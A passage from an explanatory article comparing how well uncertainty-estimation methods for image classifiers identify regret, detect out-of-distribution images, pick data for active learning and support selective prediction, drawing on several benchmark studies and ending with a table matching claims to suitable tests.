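| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.688 | 0.29 |
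| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 1.61 |

The top two predictions have almost the same entropy, but only one could be better. The bottom prediction has very low entropy and the largest regret.

Regret is a natural quantity to test measures of epistemic uncertainty against, because the common ones already estimate it. With an exact Bayesian model, for example, mutual information equals the regret averaged over the posterior.

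Nobody knows p for an ordinary photograph with one label. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets in which many people had labelled each image, and treated the vote shares as the true probabilities. The main dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### Ranking fourteen methods

They compared fourteen methods, including dropout sampling, deep ensembles, SWAG, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty and evidential networks. For each method, they sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by the method's epistemic score, accepted a growing share of them, starting with the lowest scores, and averaged the regret of the accepted images. They then ranked the methods by regret, using the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that 0 is the best possible order and 1 is a random one.

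They also ranked the methods by how well the same scores detected OOD images, using CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set and far-OOD sets from OpenOOD v1.5. They ranked the methods on active learning too, and on selective prediction, in which the model refuses the cases it is least certain about to reduce its errors.

The study also included eight smaller datasets from the DCIC collection, with subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, a set of faces whose ages people had guessed. The DCIC column gives medians over the datasets with a stable regret ranking. The OOD images for each DCIC dataset came from the other datasets in the collection. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

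| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | Face ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and near-OOD detection | 0.18 | 0.21 (one OOD group) | 0.64 |
| Regret and far-OOD detection | 0.04 | – | 0.47 |
| Near-OOD and far-OOD detection | 0.92 | – | 0.74 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, a method's rank at OOD detection barely predicts its rank at identifying regret, with a correlation of 0.18. Training noise can't explain this, because the regret rankings from two random seeds correlated at 0.93. But with only fourteen methods, the estimate is imprecise. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance alone would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If one treats the methods as a sample from a larger population, the measured value is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4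 to 0.65.

The result also depends on the loss. With two other losses, the squared error of the probabilities (the Brier loss) and the error rate, the correlations between regret and OOD detection ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. Regret rankings under different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44. So regret isn't a single measure either, and a paper that uses it has to specify the loss.

The correlations with OOD detection were clearly higher for the face data. All the methods there used features from the same fixed, pretrained network, which may have left fewer ways for them to differ. But the task was also age regression, and the near-OOD images were drawings, dolls and animals, so the cause is hard to isolate.

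Selective prediction agreed with regret almost everywhere, but Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the data. On CIFAR-10H, the images with high regret are nearly the same as those with high total loss. When they trained on full vote distributions instead of single labels, more of the remaining loss was unavoidable, and the two rankings could differ. On one set of tree images, the correlation was 0.98 with single labels and 0.25 with vote distributions.

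They list several limitations. Annotators' votes only stand in for the true probabilities. The regret compares a network with the best predictor of any kind, so it includes errors from poor design or incomplete training as well as from too little data. They used one network architecture per dataset and three seeds, or five for the faces.

### Does this apply to held-out classes?

The networks in that study trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the OOD images came from outside CIFAR-10 rather than from held-out classes. The density-ratio argument applies unchanged to a class split because it covers any two distributions of images, but the measured correlations may not hold there.

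The low correlation with regret probably holds for class splits too, but this is a guess. The 0.92 agreement between near and far OOD detection suggests that the choice of OOD images matters little for the ranking, and CIFAR-100 is fairly similar to a set of held-out classes. However, a class split changes the classifier as well as the OOD images, and the energy score performed poorly on held-out ImageNet classes in Xia and Bouganis's experiments.

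Checking this would need no new labels. One could train the fourteen methods on five CIFAR-10 classes, measure regret on the test images of those classes, and measure detection on the other five. Some annotators will have voted for a held-out class, for example by calling a cat a dog, so the experimenter would have to drop those votes and rescale the rest.

Regret is undefined for the held-out images. A truck has no true probabilities over airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, so no prediction for it can be close to or far from the best one. Regret and detection are therefore different quantities measured on different images, and the disagreement between their rankings doesn't make the held-out-class test a bad test of OOD detection.

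### Other comparisons across several tasks

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods on thirteen tasks and found that none was best on every task. On ImageNet, for example, evidential networks were considerably better than the rest at giving higher uncertainty to their own mistakes. But they were also less accurate, and the advantage disappeared in comparisons at similar accuracy.

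The main ImageNet test used corrupted pictures of known classes as OOD images, so its results concern covariate shift and are little evidence about new classes. The Mahalanobis method did best there, probably because it had been tuned on the same type and strength of corruption. Its lead disappeared when the corruption was slightly stronger. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 correlated at 0.5 or less with the ranking on ImageNet. A good curve on five CIFAR-10 classes is therefore weak evidence about the same method at a larger scale, even for the same task.

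Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet for every method that produces both. They took this as a failure to separate the two. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may also be correlated, and measured a correlation of 0.87 between them on CIFAR-10H. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection and estimated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is at most 0.45. Each group may be right about the dataset it used.

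*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also finds that the best measure depends on the task. Mutual information was the best of three epistemic measures for OOD detection with CIFAR-10 as the known data, but for selective prediction the best measure was the one built from the loss the user cares about.

In the 2026 *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues also found that how well a method compares with others depends on the task. On ImageNet, a plain single network was hard to beat at selective prediction, but ensembles clearly beat it at far-OOD detection. Evidential networks were among the worst detectors and were also consistently worse than the single network at selective prediction.

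Their active-learning results are the most surprising if you expect epistemic uncertainty to identify useful data. Choosing images by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty, and on two tabular datasets most methods did no better than a single network given randomly chosen examples. Paplhám and colleagues found something similar on DCIC, where choosing images by their true regret, which no real method has access to, worked about as well as random choice or worse. A label is valuable if it improves predictions on many other images, and an unusual image with a large regret may have few others like it.

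### Matching the test to the claim

A paper that claims better uncertainty estimates should therefore say what someone would do with them. The test then follows from the use.

| Claim about a method | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| It spots new classes | Entropy curves and AUROC for held-out classes, over several class splits |
| It can refuse likely errors | Accuracy on the accepted images of known classes as the share of refusals grows |
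| It chooses useful data to label | Accuracy after retraining on the chosen images, at several labelling budgets |
| It estimates how far its predictions are from the best possible | Regret on images with many human labels |
| It approximates the Bayesian posterior well | Comparison with a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a small network |

The baseline for refusing errors is a single network with an ordinary softmax score. For choosing data, the experimenter should also give each method randomly chosen images. When Hofman and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, ensembles given random images already matched a single network that chose its own, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from better predictions rather than better choices of images.
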